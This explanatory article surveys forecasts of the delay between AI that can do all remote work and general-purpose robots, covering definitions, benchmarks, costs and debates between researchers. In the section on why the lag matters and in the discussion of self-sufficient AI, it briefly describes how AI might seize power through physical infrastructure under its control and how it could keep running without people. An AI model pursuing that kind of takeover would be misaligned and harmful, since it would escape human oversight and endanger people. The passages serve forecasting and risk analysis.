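# Estimates of the lag between cognitive AGI and general-purpose robots

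## Why physical work may be automated later than cognitive work

The robotics lag is the time between the arrival of AI that can do people's mental work and the arrival of robots that can do their physical work. Many forecasters expect software to replace accountants and programmers before robots replace plumbers, care assistants and warehouse pickers. People who study AI disagree widely about how long the lag will be.

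Cognitive AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, through a computer, at a competitive cost. A system that did a bookkeeper's job for ten times a bookkeeper's pay would not qualify. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the social effects of very fast AI progress, uses a similar standard, requiring AI to outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is a higher bar, meaning AI far better than the best people in virtually every cognitive field.

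A general-purpose robot is a machine, or a set of machines controlled by one AI, that can do most manual tasks without an engineer setting it up for each. Factories have used robots for decades, but an arm that welds car doors can't do another job until someone reprograms it. A general-purpose robot could stack shelves and then change bed linen. It need not look human. Many firms build humanoids because most physical equipment suits human bodies, but Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how robots might build more robots, predicts that other shapes will eventually prove more efficient.

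### Cognitive AI and robots in late 2026

The strongest cognitive systems are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, reason and operate software. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that the model probably marked the start of AGI, according to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). By the company's own figures in *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the model with designing three working electronic devices from scratch and solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. Outside checks are rarer. METR, a research organisation that measures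 what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR also found that human researchers still control the work. Anthropic would need them much less if AI could already do all remote work at a competitive price.

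Robots have improved quickly too, from a far lower base. Playground runs a leaderboard of robot-control software that rates each system by its odds of beating an older one. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts the gain at more than ninefold in the three months to November, against 2.4-fold in the twelve months before. Two general language models now top the ranking, above every system designed specifically for robots. Their abilities are still patchy. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the AI testing company Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, let them practise, and then scored them in unfamiliar rooms. The best of the nine, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and played a toy piano without fault, but Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*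 reports that no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and that all nine together put five dishes in the rack in 90 trials. On physical robots, the Chinese firm X Square Robot claims 55.1% success on 312 tasks without special preparation for any of them, though Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) notes that no independent tester produced the figure. Few robots do paid manual work. According to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went into research, data gathering or entertainment.

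### Reasons to expect a delay

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers fairly easily, but could not match the eyesight and movement of a one-year-old child. The observation that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing, balancing and grasping, but very little time to refine abstract reasoning. People underrate the older skills because they use them without effort.

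Moravec's observation does not include a timetable, and machines now routinely perform some of the skills he thought were hard for them, such as recognising faces. It also applied most strongly to hand-written programs. Nobody can write down the rules by which a person picks up a wet glass, but machine learning systems need examples rather than written rules.

Training data is scarce for physical work. Forethought, whose note sets out the usual reasons for expecting a delay, points out that office work leaves documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings for an AI to learn from. A plumber's work leaves no such record of grip, angle and force. Robot firms therefore have to create their data. One method is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while the system records the movements. The Shanghai firm AgiBot does this in a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" that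 contains a mock convenience store. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the November 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, describes another Chinese firm, Maniformer, which pays people about $12 an hour to do housework with its hand-held grippers. Maniformer pays only for usable hours and rejects much of what contractors send in, sometimes because they worked too fast.

Spending on training data can improve a robot's performance. Figure, an American humanoid maker, tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes that were new to it, where it had to pick up toys, fold towels and make beds. According to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*, the robot finished the whole task in 56% of attempts after prior training on the firm's recordings of human behaviour, and in 9% without that training. These are Figure's own numbers, and three chores are a small part of housework,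 but the gap between the two versions is large.

Simulation is a faster substitute for real-world practice, since a computer can run a movement thousands of times in seconds. But the robot then learns to handle the simulated world rather than the real one. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot performs a routine well until an obstacle such as a kerb or a small child gets in the way.

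The shortage of robot training data is a weaker reason to expect a lag now than it was at the start of 2026. OpenAI's Astra can control a robot arm from video footage, although OpenAI did not design it to act in the physical world. Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, succeeded 64.9% of the time on RoboDojo, a benchmark for controlling two arms. According to ChinaTalk, that is far above many specialist robotics models. If general models already have most of the skill, robot firms will have less data to buy. Robots in use would also collect data, and one Californian robotics executive thinks a fleet of 10,000 would gather it much faster than YouTube gains video.

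Forethought also argues that cognitive tasks are less wide-ranging than physical ones, "especially for key domains like AI R&D". This is convincing for AI research, the work that AI firms most want to automate, because a research programmer repeatedly edits code, runs it and reads the result, while a handyman works in a different house every day. The claim is weaker for cognitive work as a whole, because teaching, law and sales are not narrow either. But small changes in a scene do make robots much less reliable. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five robot-control systems on tasks that require everyday physical sense. No system succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success fell below 20% when something hid or covered the object the robot had to find, and to zero when the object was inside a container. The five systems differ in design but failed in much the same ways, so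 the cause is unlikely to be specific to one laboratory, though the tests did not include the general language models that took the lead in November. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, acknowledges that its humanoid robot, Optimus, also struggles to complete varied tasks independently, according to TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'*.

Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. A program can usually go back to a saved copy and try again, but a robot cannot undo breaking a plate. When Artificial Analysis added a breakable dish to its simulation and told the models that it was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark published on 28 November 2026, tests models on complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. In one mode the AI moves a pair of free-floating grippers and a camera, and in the other it controls a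 simulated robot with two arms and ordinary limits of reach. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Fable 5.2 finished 5 of the 16 jobs with the floating grippers. None of the nine models finished any job with the robot body. Sixteen jobs is a small sample, but the models were the same in both modes, so the drop to zero comes from the body and its limits.

Better software can quickly reduce some of this friction. In an experiment by Robocurve that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra controlled real robot arms and took a median of 16.6 minutes to stand three bottles upright, using $164 of computing on an average attempt. With the same model and improved control tools, the time fell to 4 minutes and the cost to under $13. Wear is harder to deal with. Getting a robot to do a task once is much easier than getting it to do the task hundreds of times a day for years in a dusty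 factory or a greasy kitchen. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. One roboticist told ChinaTalk that solving the robot's "brain" tomorrow would take the field only about 20% of the way to any real effect on the world. That is one person's guess, but it fits with how much of the remaining work is mechanical.

Finally, a firm that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but each robot has to be built. Forethought expects that making millions of humanoids will still take years after somebody develops a perfect one, because of factory construction and supply constraints. These constraints delay the point at which there are enough robots to matter, though not the first capable robot.

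Costs also fall at different speeds. Forethought estimates that the calculations AI chips perform per dollar double about every two years and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year, while the efficiency of robot technology doubles perhaps every one to four years. Over four years, those rates would cut the cost of a given amount of AI work by a factor of at least 64, and of robot work by a factor of 2 to 16. The robot rate is a guess, and Forethought describes the whole note as rough, but even the fastest robot rate in its range is slower than the combined rate for AI.

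### Why the length matters

The lag determines how much warning manual workers get before robots can do their jobs. If it lasts a year, builders and office staff will lose their jobs at nearly the same time, with no obvious other work to move into. If it lasts twenty years, manual work will remain a large source of employment, and office workers displaced by AI will compete for it. AI may closely supervise this work. Forethought expects a stage it calls AI-directed human labour, in which AI systems watch workers through phones or other sensors and tell them in real time what to do next. This stage doesn't require better machines, so it could begin soon after cognitive AGI.

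Economic growth depends on the lag because production also requires physical work. A cognitive AGI could design a factory or a drug in an afternoon, but people would still have to build the factory and test the drug. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects research to speed up most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in those that rely on slow or expensive experiments. Once robots can do all the work of making robots, physical output can grow as software does, with each generation of machines building a larger one. Forethought calls this the industrial explosion. If the lag is short, it would follow soon after cognitive AGI, and a country that led in both AI and robotics could gain a decisive military advantage.

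The lag also determines how long AI will depend on people. AI systems run on chips, power stations and data centres that people build and repair, so an AI that got rid of its human workforce too early would soon stop running. Forethought notes that many of the ways AI might seize power rely on new physical infrastructure under AI control. Those routes would open sooner if capable robots arrived in large numbers sooner.

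Published estimates of the robotics lag range from about a year to several decades. The starting AI milestone and the kind of robot at the endpoint differ among estimates.

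## What counts as the start and the end of the lag

Two forecasters can agree on the date of every event and still report very different lags if one measures to the first working general-purpose robot and the other to the point when robots do most of the world's manual work. Readers can't interpret an estimate of the lag unless the forecaster defines both its start and its end.

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, has claimed that once AI can do most knowledge work, capable robots will arrive "within a few years at most". When a reader asked how plausible this was, Newman argued that robot software is improving through the same methods that produced language models, that AI that can do most knowledge work would speed up robotics further, and that investors will pour in money once general robots seem within reach. He added that this was "all handwaving" and that he knew less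 about the hardware.

Newman starts the lag when AI can do most knowledge work, which is earlier than cognitive AGI, since cognitive AGI can do essentially all of it. He ends it when robots are "highly capable", but doesn't specify their price or number. The reader had asked about the lag because industries that depend on physical labour produce more than a quarter of American GDP. Robots would have to be cheap and numerous to take over that work, so even if Newman is right, people could still be doing most of it at the end of the few years he estimates.

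### Where the clock starts

Newman raised the underlying problem in 2023, in *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*. He asked whether we have AGI when a single human-level system fills an entire data centre, or only when a business can order 1,000 affordable android workers for Monday morning. Cost alone could put years between the two. By his figures, the cost of running AI of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years, so a system that costs $1,000 an hour would need about three years to reach $30 an hour and six to reach $1. Cognitive AGI has to compete with people on cost, so the lag starts later than the first laboratory demonstration. An author who starts at a $1,000-an-hour demonstration could report a lag three years longer, for the same robots, than one who starts when the system costs $30 an hour.

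Some authors start the lag when AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), has separate milestones for an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher. The first can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI, and the second also makes that company's human researchers obsolete. Neither has to be good at bookkeeping or law, so both could arrive before cognitive AGI.

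Even "automated AI research" can refer to several levels of capability. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, defines three by imagining that all the people in a field disappear. AI reaches adequacy when the field could still make some progress without them. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the AI. Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. The choice of level could therefore change a lag by about three years. She warns that for people who expect powerful AI soon, a new definition can double or triple their median forecast.

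The lag is shorter when measured from superintelligence than from automated coding. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best people is twice as large as the best people's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, gives a 60% chance that it arrives less than three years after the Automated Coder. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo expects it to arrive sooner after that milestone. In a 2026 comment on the project's blog, Lifland attributed much of the difference to their estimates of how fast AI improves at choosing which experiments to run. When he replaced Kokotajlo's value with his own, the time between the two milestones rose from 1 year to 1.75 years. Converting a lag measured from automated coding into one measured from superintelligence requires subtracting this disputed interval.

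Other definitions of AGI include physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line* recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car" and play office politics. The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, calls for a machine that can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that only AI with a body could pass. Many expert surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes as systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Many professions are manual, so this definition includes physical work too.

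If the starting point includes physical tasks, part of the lag is zero by definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as purely cognitive, but uses a separate term, Replacement AI, for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Replacement AI can't arrive before capable, affordable robots, so the lag between them is zero, though the lag to large numbers of robots may not be. The definition that prompted Newman's 2023 post also required human-level robots in mass quantities at under $25 an hour, which removes that lag too. These definitions shorten the lag by moving its start later, without making robots arrive sooner.

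Some definitions of AGI don't make clear whether it includes physical work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If physical industries produce only a little over a quarter of the economy, AI could meet that standard without doing any physical work. METR's *AGI* is clearer. It limits the term to AI that can do the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months, and lists general-purpose robots as a possible later result. The lag began in September 2026 if one accepts OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra probably marked the start of AGI, but it probably hasn't begun if AGI requires AI to do essentially all remote work.

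### Four finish lines

The capability lag ends when at least one robot, even a prototype, can do most manual tasks about as well as a person, whatever it costs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*, a debate with Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. If it worked well enough while it ran, it would cross the capability line but no other. A good demonstration video is not enough to show that a robot has crossed this line. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, judges robots by their reliability, speed and cost at each task and by how well they adapt to new places and objects. The capability line depends on all of these except cost.

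Cost parity is the point at which a robot can do the work a person does in an hour for no more than an hour of that person's labor costs. A robot that works at half a person's speed needs two hours to do that work, and both hours count towards its cost. Wages vary by job and country, so a date for cost parity has to specify both. A robot could undercut an electrician in Zurich years before it undercuts a seamstress in Dhaka.

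Deployment scale is the point at which enough robots are at work to replace a stated share of human physical labour. That share depends on the robots' speed and working hours as well as their number. A fleet of 100 million robots that match human speed and work 20 hours a day, every day, would do the work of 350 million people on 40-hour weeks. At half that speed and 12 hours a day, the same fleet would do the work of about 105 million.

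Reaching this point can take much longer than building the first good robot. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says making things work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He gives the example of Waymo's driverless taxis, which are still few compared with the number of cars in San Francisco. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

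In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, separates the same two delays, the time it takes to work out what machines to build and the time it takes to build enough of them. He expects the design problem to add little delay after AGI, but the shortage of machines to slow growth for several years. His conclusion that robots are "probably not the bottleneck" concerns design and is not a forecast that robots will be everywhere soon after AGI.

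The last end point is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and expand itself with no human labour. Cotra's test in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) is whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips from it and build robots to do all this. The result depends on what work people have handed over as well as on what AI can do. Cotra notes that if people still built and maintained the power plants, the AI might struggle to replace those workers in time, even if it could have learned their work. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether the few remaining workers are essential.

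Which threshold matters depends on the question. For a bricklayer worried about wages, the relevant ones are cost parity and deployment scale in his own trade. Newman writes that a few expert-level systems in one laboratory might be enough to design a biological weapon, but that transforming the whole economy would take many millions of them, probably with bodies.

### Hard cases

Whether a robot that needs a remote human operator for one hour in ten counts as capable depends on how those hours are spread. A robot that does nine kinds of job alone and hands over the tenth can do most manual tasks, but one that gets stuck for a few minutes in almost every job can finish very little by itself and does not count as capable. Cost parity is simpler, because the operator's pay becomes part of the robot's hourly cost. The 100 million robots that replace 350 million people would need 35 million operators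 on 40-hour weeks, and a fleet that relied on human operators could never be self-sufficient. But operating a robot from a distance is remote work, so cognitive AGI might be able to take over the operators' jobs.

A fleet of specialised machines can cross any of the four lines without including a humanoid. Excavators, arms on wheels and drones under one AI count together as a general-purpose robot if they cover most manual tasks between them, so a forecast that only counts humanoids could miss the crossing. It is unclear whether specialised machines can cover the last few percent. Lee expects them to do 95% to 99% of a job while a person carries the parts over or fixes the machine when it breaks, which could bring large-scale deployment without self-sufficiency. He treats sales of humanoids as an early warning that machines are starting to do the last few percent too. Binder thinks a machine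 can often do without hands because an engineer can mount the tool directly on it, but even he relies mainly on bodies somewhat like ours for installation and repair.

A robot that works only in factories fails the capability test, though perhaps by less than expected. Binder examined the jobs needed in an American economy devoted to building more robots and chips, and found that about a third of the tasks require movement and dexterity. Factory jobs account for half of that manual work, outdoor jobs such as construction for 32%, and maintenance and repair for 18%. A factory robot could do a much smaller share of the manual work in the economy as a whole, which also includes cooking, cleaning and care. It could still reach cost parity in factories, and it could reach deployment scale if that were defined as, for instance, doing half of all assembly work. It could not keep AI running without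 people, who would still have to do work such as repairing power lines.

### One invented timeline

In an invented timeline, cognitive AGI arrives in January 2030, a laboratory demonstrates a capable robot in the middle of 2031, and robots reach cost parity at the start of 2032. By January 2037, 100 million robots are at work, and in January 2042 AI becomes self-sufficient. The table also includes two other invented starting points, an automated AI researcher in January 2028 and superintelligence in January 2031.

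| Finish line | Date | Years from automated AI researcher | Years from cognitive AGI | Years from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Mid-2031 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost parity | January 2032 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Deployment scale (100 million robots) | January 2037 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Self-sufficiency | January 2042 | 14 | 12 | 11 |

Measured from cognitive AGI, the lag is 1.5, 2, 7 or 12 years, depending on the end point. With the other starting points, it ranges from six months to 14 years. Every cell describes the same course of events, so two people who quote six months and 14 years could have identical expectations, and averaging their figures would be meaningless.

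### Stages that overlap, and robots that come first

Real dates might not follow the neat order of the invented ones. Factories can start buying robots for well-paid or dangerous jobs long before robots are cheap enough for most work. Cost parity for much of the economy might even come before capability. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs. Binder expects engineers to improve robot designs while factories are already producing robots, so adding design time to building time would count some years twice.

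Self-sufficiency could also come before robots replace a large share of human labour. In Binder's calculation, an economy that only has to build more of itself needs almost no waiters, babysitters or lawyers. Its robots also don't have to be as cheap as human workers, since the AI would have no people left to hire. Cotra adds that very advanced AI might skip large robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. That route is much more speculative, and she and Lee disagree about how soon AI could discover such technology.

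Robotics also keeps advancing before AGI arrives. Binder points out that if AGI arrives in 2036, millions of robots could already be at work and the industry making them could be much larger. The lag can therefore be shorter if AGI arrives later.

The later AGI arrives, the shorter the lag. If robotics still needs R years of ordinary progress when AGI arrives, and AGI then makes it k times as fast, the lag is R divided by k. In the invented timeline, AGI arrives in January 2030 and the lag is 1.5 years. If k is 4, robotics was then six years of ordinary progress away from a capable robot, and would have produced one without AGI in January 2036. If AGI came in January 2034 instead, two years of ordinary progress would remain and the lag would be six months. The robot would arrive in the middle of 2034, three years later than before, even though the lag was a year shorter. If AGI came in January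 2038, the robot would already have existed for two years, and the lag would be minus two years.

The calculation assumes that robotics progresses independently of general AI until AGI arrives, which is doubtful now that general language models top a leaderboard of robot-control software. If AGI is late because general AI progress has slowed, robot software will probably slow too, and robotics will have a smaller head start than the formula implies. The lag shrinks most if AGI is late for a reason that has little to do with controlling a robot, such as a remaining weakness in long research projects.

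For some tasks the lag is already negative. Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver in more than ten American cities, and Amazon has over a million robots in its warehouses. Epoch AI finds that robots that navigate are in commercial use, while most handling and assembly tasks remain largely in the laboratory. *Myth*, by RethinkX, a think tank that campaigns on technological disruption, argues that machines can displace labour on a large scale whether or not AGI ever appears. It gives reasonable evidence that robots can start useful work before they can handle every situation alone, but this falls far short of showing that they can replace a large share of workers.

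A negative lag is possible for capability, cost parity and deployment. It is much harder to imagine for self-sufficiency, because AI that runs mines, chip factories and power grids without people must also do the engineering, planning and research that keep them running, and AI that can do all that is already close to cognitive AGI.

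## Whether an AI that can do all remote work could also run robots

Damon Binder thinks an AI that can do all remote work could also run robots, and that the capability lag will therefore be short. He argues that such an AI must already be good at real-time control, spatial reasoning, predicting how objects move and learning on the job, and that it could learn to operate machines much as a person does when handed the controls. In his view, existing machines can physically do most manual tasks if controlled competently, and engineers can redesign most of the remaining tasks so that they no longer need human hands. If all this is right, the only work left after cognitive AGI is to design some new machines and manufacture a great many of them.

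### From remote work to operating machines

People already do a good deal of physical work remotely, such as directing air traffic, flying drones and performing surgery through robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) accepts that someone could define AGI to cover programming and paperwork but not these jobs, and that such a system is logically possible. He thinks AI development is unlikely to produce one, because other remote work, such as mechanical engineering and animation, requires the same abilities. He also expects AI to learn to control machines quickly. A person can operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months, and even the hardest machines take at most several thousand hours to master. An AI that learns as well as a person should need no longer, and its developer could then copy the skill to any number of robots.

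The strength of the argument that an AI able to do all remote work could also run robots depends on whether operating a robot from a distance counts as remote work. If it does, cognitive AGI can run robots by definition, but the lag is short only because cognitive AGI is then reached later. If it doesn't, the argument assumes that skill at animation or mechanical design carries over to moving a robot arm. Most remote jobs, such as bookkeeping and translation, require no quick control, and an engineer designing a gearbox on a screen can take hours over one dimension. An AI could therefore do nearly all of this work and still control a robot clumsily.

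### What general models can do with robots in 2026

Experiments since September 2026 suggest that cognitive skill and skill at controlling robots are connected, though loosely. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested three language models on the 42 simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. At each turn, the model received three camera views and the positions of the robot's two arms, then chose where the grippers should go next. Motion-planning software with no learned skills carried out the move. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts and averaged 22.5% over the benchmark's five categories, while the best of the 40 specialised robot systems on the public leaderboard scored 19.3%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.9% with the same set-up.

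The jump from 0.9% to 22.5% is what Binder's argument would predict if general progress also improves physical skill. But although the researchers did no robot training for the test, they could not rule out robot data in OpenAI's training. They also gave the language models a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialised systems did not have.

Astra's results varied widely between tasks. It succeeded on 31% of attempts at open-ended tasks, against 2% for the best specialised system, DM0.5, but on only 4% of attempts at precision tasks, against DM0.5's 17%. It arranged numbers to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised system did so in more than 5%. It never got tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. It also never succeeded at tic-tac-toe, most likely because it had trouble handling the pieces, since it surely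 knows the rules.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined where Astra's movements go wrong by having it state its intention with each action on 12 benchmarks, then judging whether the action achieved it. The most common failure on general tasks was a bad grasp. Three in five of those happened as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too far to one side or at the wrong depth. When the task was to fit one part into another using only cameras, Astra usually picked up the part but could not line it up to the millimetre.

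The same study found that Astra could correct its own failed actions, an ability most trained robot systems lack. About half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action that it then corrected, and it eventually corrected 58% of its failed actions. However, it corrected only about a third of its alignment errors, and extra tries did not help. Du and colleagues used Astra to judge whether its actions had succeeded, which could have inflated the results. On 400 actions that people labelled independently, Astra agreed with them 79% of the time. Agreement rose above 90% only after the annotators reviewed the disputed cases and accepted most of Astra's judgments.

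Binder's argument has the weakest support so far on fast learning, the part that matters most for the length of the lag. In 340 matched comparisons, Astra's overall success rate fell when Zhang and colleagues showed it one example of a task before it tried a new layout. A person would normally do better after watching someone else. Astra is not yet a cognitive AGI, and a system that could do all remote work would presumably learn better from examples, but nobody has demonstrated that ability with robots.

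Benchmark scores may also understate what the models can do. According to *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 models as robot operators, researchers who tested Claude models on robotics tasks found that results depended strongly on how they connected the model to the robot. Robocurve's bottle experiment fits that finding, since better control tools cut Astra's time by three quarters. Each group has also picked its own benchmarks and settings, as *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) points out, so one group's success rate is not a general measure of robot skill.

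### Slow models and fast movements

Large AI models react too slowly to tighten a robot's grip on a slipping glass, as a waiter does by reflex. In the RoboDojo tests, Astra saw the result of a move only after the arm had finished it, so it could not correct a reach halfway, and it missed an object moving along a conveyor belt.

Binder agrees that dexterous work needs a fast control loop and that today's large models cannot run one. He doesn't treat this as a hard limit because future models may run many times faster than a person thinks. In the meantime, a large model can decide what to do while a small, fast one moves the hand, as in Figure's Helix, whose small model issues commands 200 times a second.

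This kind of division of labour worked moderately well in tests by the Chinese robot maker Galbot. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) paired Astra with π0.5, a trained robot controller, and reached 48% success on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. With a multi-fingered hand, a combined system succeeded in five of ten trials, while Astra alone struggled to coordinate the finger contacts. Steering a robot around a building was much easier for Astra, which followed spoken-style directions to the right place 92% of the time.

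These results make the speed of large models a minor obstacle to Binder's conclusion. A cognitive AGI could do the remote part of a robotics engineer's job, which includes training fast controllers, and then supervise those controllers instead of directing every movement itself. The remaining question is how long it would need to train good controllers, which depends on data.

Binder is optimistic about getting enough training data because most hand movements are short. A grasp or small adjustment lasts a second or two, so a fleet of robot arms or a simulator could run through huge numbers of them. This is plausible for picking up boxes but less so for handling soft, slippery or tightly fitting objects, because simulators reproduce their contact forces poorly. An AI could help write better simulators, since that is programming and physics, but someone would still have to check them against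 real objects.

### Touch and the human hand

Binder argues that existing machines can do most manual tasks, citing what they already do under human control. He notes that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles. Operators used such machines only where a person could not go, so these examples show that the machines can do skilled work, but not that they can do it quickly or cheaply. More recently, an operator in a virtual-reality headset used 1X's home robot NEO to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. Binder calls such performances slow and clumsy, but he thinks they show the least that the robot's body can do, since remote control is itself awkward.

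He also argues that hands matter less than people suppose. Some amputees farm, weld and do construction work with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and gives almost no sense of touch. People with numb fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but they can still hold a full glass without spilling.

Brooks takes the opposite view of the hand in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match, fumbled it once she had it, and took four times as long. She still had feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, which is more than most robots have.

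Brooks's deeper objection is about data. He argues that speech recognition and image labelling succeeded partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit sound and pictures without losing what mattered. Nobody has done this for touch. Robot makers such as Figure and Tesla were training humanoids largely on video of people working, which doesn't record the forces they apply. Even people who control a robot directly usually get no force feedback at the wrist and can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson guessed that the resulting precision was 1 to 3 centimetres. Astra's difficulty with fitting parts together by sight is consistent with Brooks's view, though better cameras or depth sensing might also help.

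Part of Brooks's case has weakened since he wrote. He cited Holson's "Humanoid Olympics", fifteen chores that any eight-year-old can do, as examples of what robots could not manage. According to Binder, the American firm Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within a few months, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Some chores that Brooks thought needed a sensitive hand can therefore be done without one. Demonstrations of chosen chores don't show that a robot can do unfamiliar ones, though, and Holson has since published a harder set that robots have yet to do.

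A reader of Brooks's essay raised the case of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that a person without touch can't find the right object in a bag by feel. He added that people without arms can't do factory jobs unless someone restructures the jobs, whereas promoters of humanoids promise robots that can do the jobs as they are.

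This exchange shows that Brooks and Binder disagree only narrowly. Brooks denies that a humanoid will soon be able to take over a person's job without changes to the job. Binder's view doesn't depend on that, because he expects firms to change the job. Brooks expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, on wheels, with one to three arms and often with simple grippers or suction cups. When another reader suggested replacing touch with other sensors, Brooks said he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras alone. He and Binder still disagree about work that nobody can restructure, such as repairs inside old buildings.

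### How much of the work needs hands

Binder tries to measure how much work would need a capable body in an industry whose only purpose is to build more of itself. He starts from US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other, and replaces the human labour in them with equivalent chips and robots. He then works out which industries such an economy would need and which occupations they employ. Using O*NET, a US database that lists the activities involved in each occupation, he weights each activity by the number of people who do it and sorts the activities into five kinds. The first row below combines two of these, unnecessary tasks and remote ones. The shares for factory, outdoor and repair work come from applying his split of the manual work to its 33% total.

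| Kind of task | Share of the tasks | What Binder expects to replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary in an automated industry, or possible remotely | About 53% | Nothing, or AI software |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors on the machine and an AI at the controls |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones and walking robots that carry them |
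| Manual work in factories | About 16.5% | Robot arms, simple grippers and wheeled carriers |
| Manual work outdoors, such as construction | About 10.5% | Heavy machines with arms and interchangeable tools |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Bodies somewhat like a human's |

The remote tasks are mostly routine record-keeping and coordination, so a cognitive AGI could certainly do them. But the percentages probably make the rest look easier than it is. They count activities and the people who do them, not hours, so a form that a mechanic fills in once a day can count as much as a repair that takes all afternoon. Many jobs also mix remote and on-site tasks. If a maintenance worker spends half her time on paperwork and AI takes it over, the factory still needs somebody on site for the other half. And although the fifteen largest occupations cover 56% of the manual work,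 the other 44% is spread over many smaller trades, each with its own awkward jobs. Binder also sorted the activities himself, and another analyst could sort them differently.

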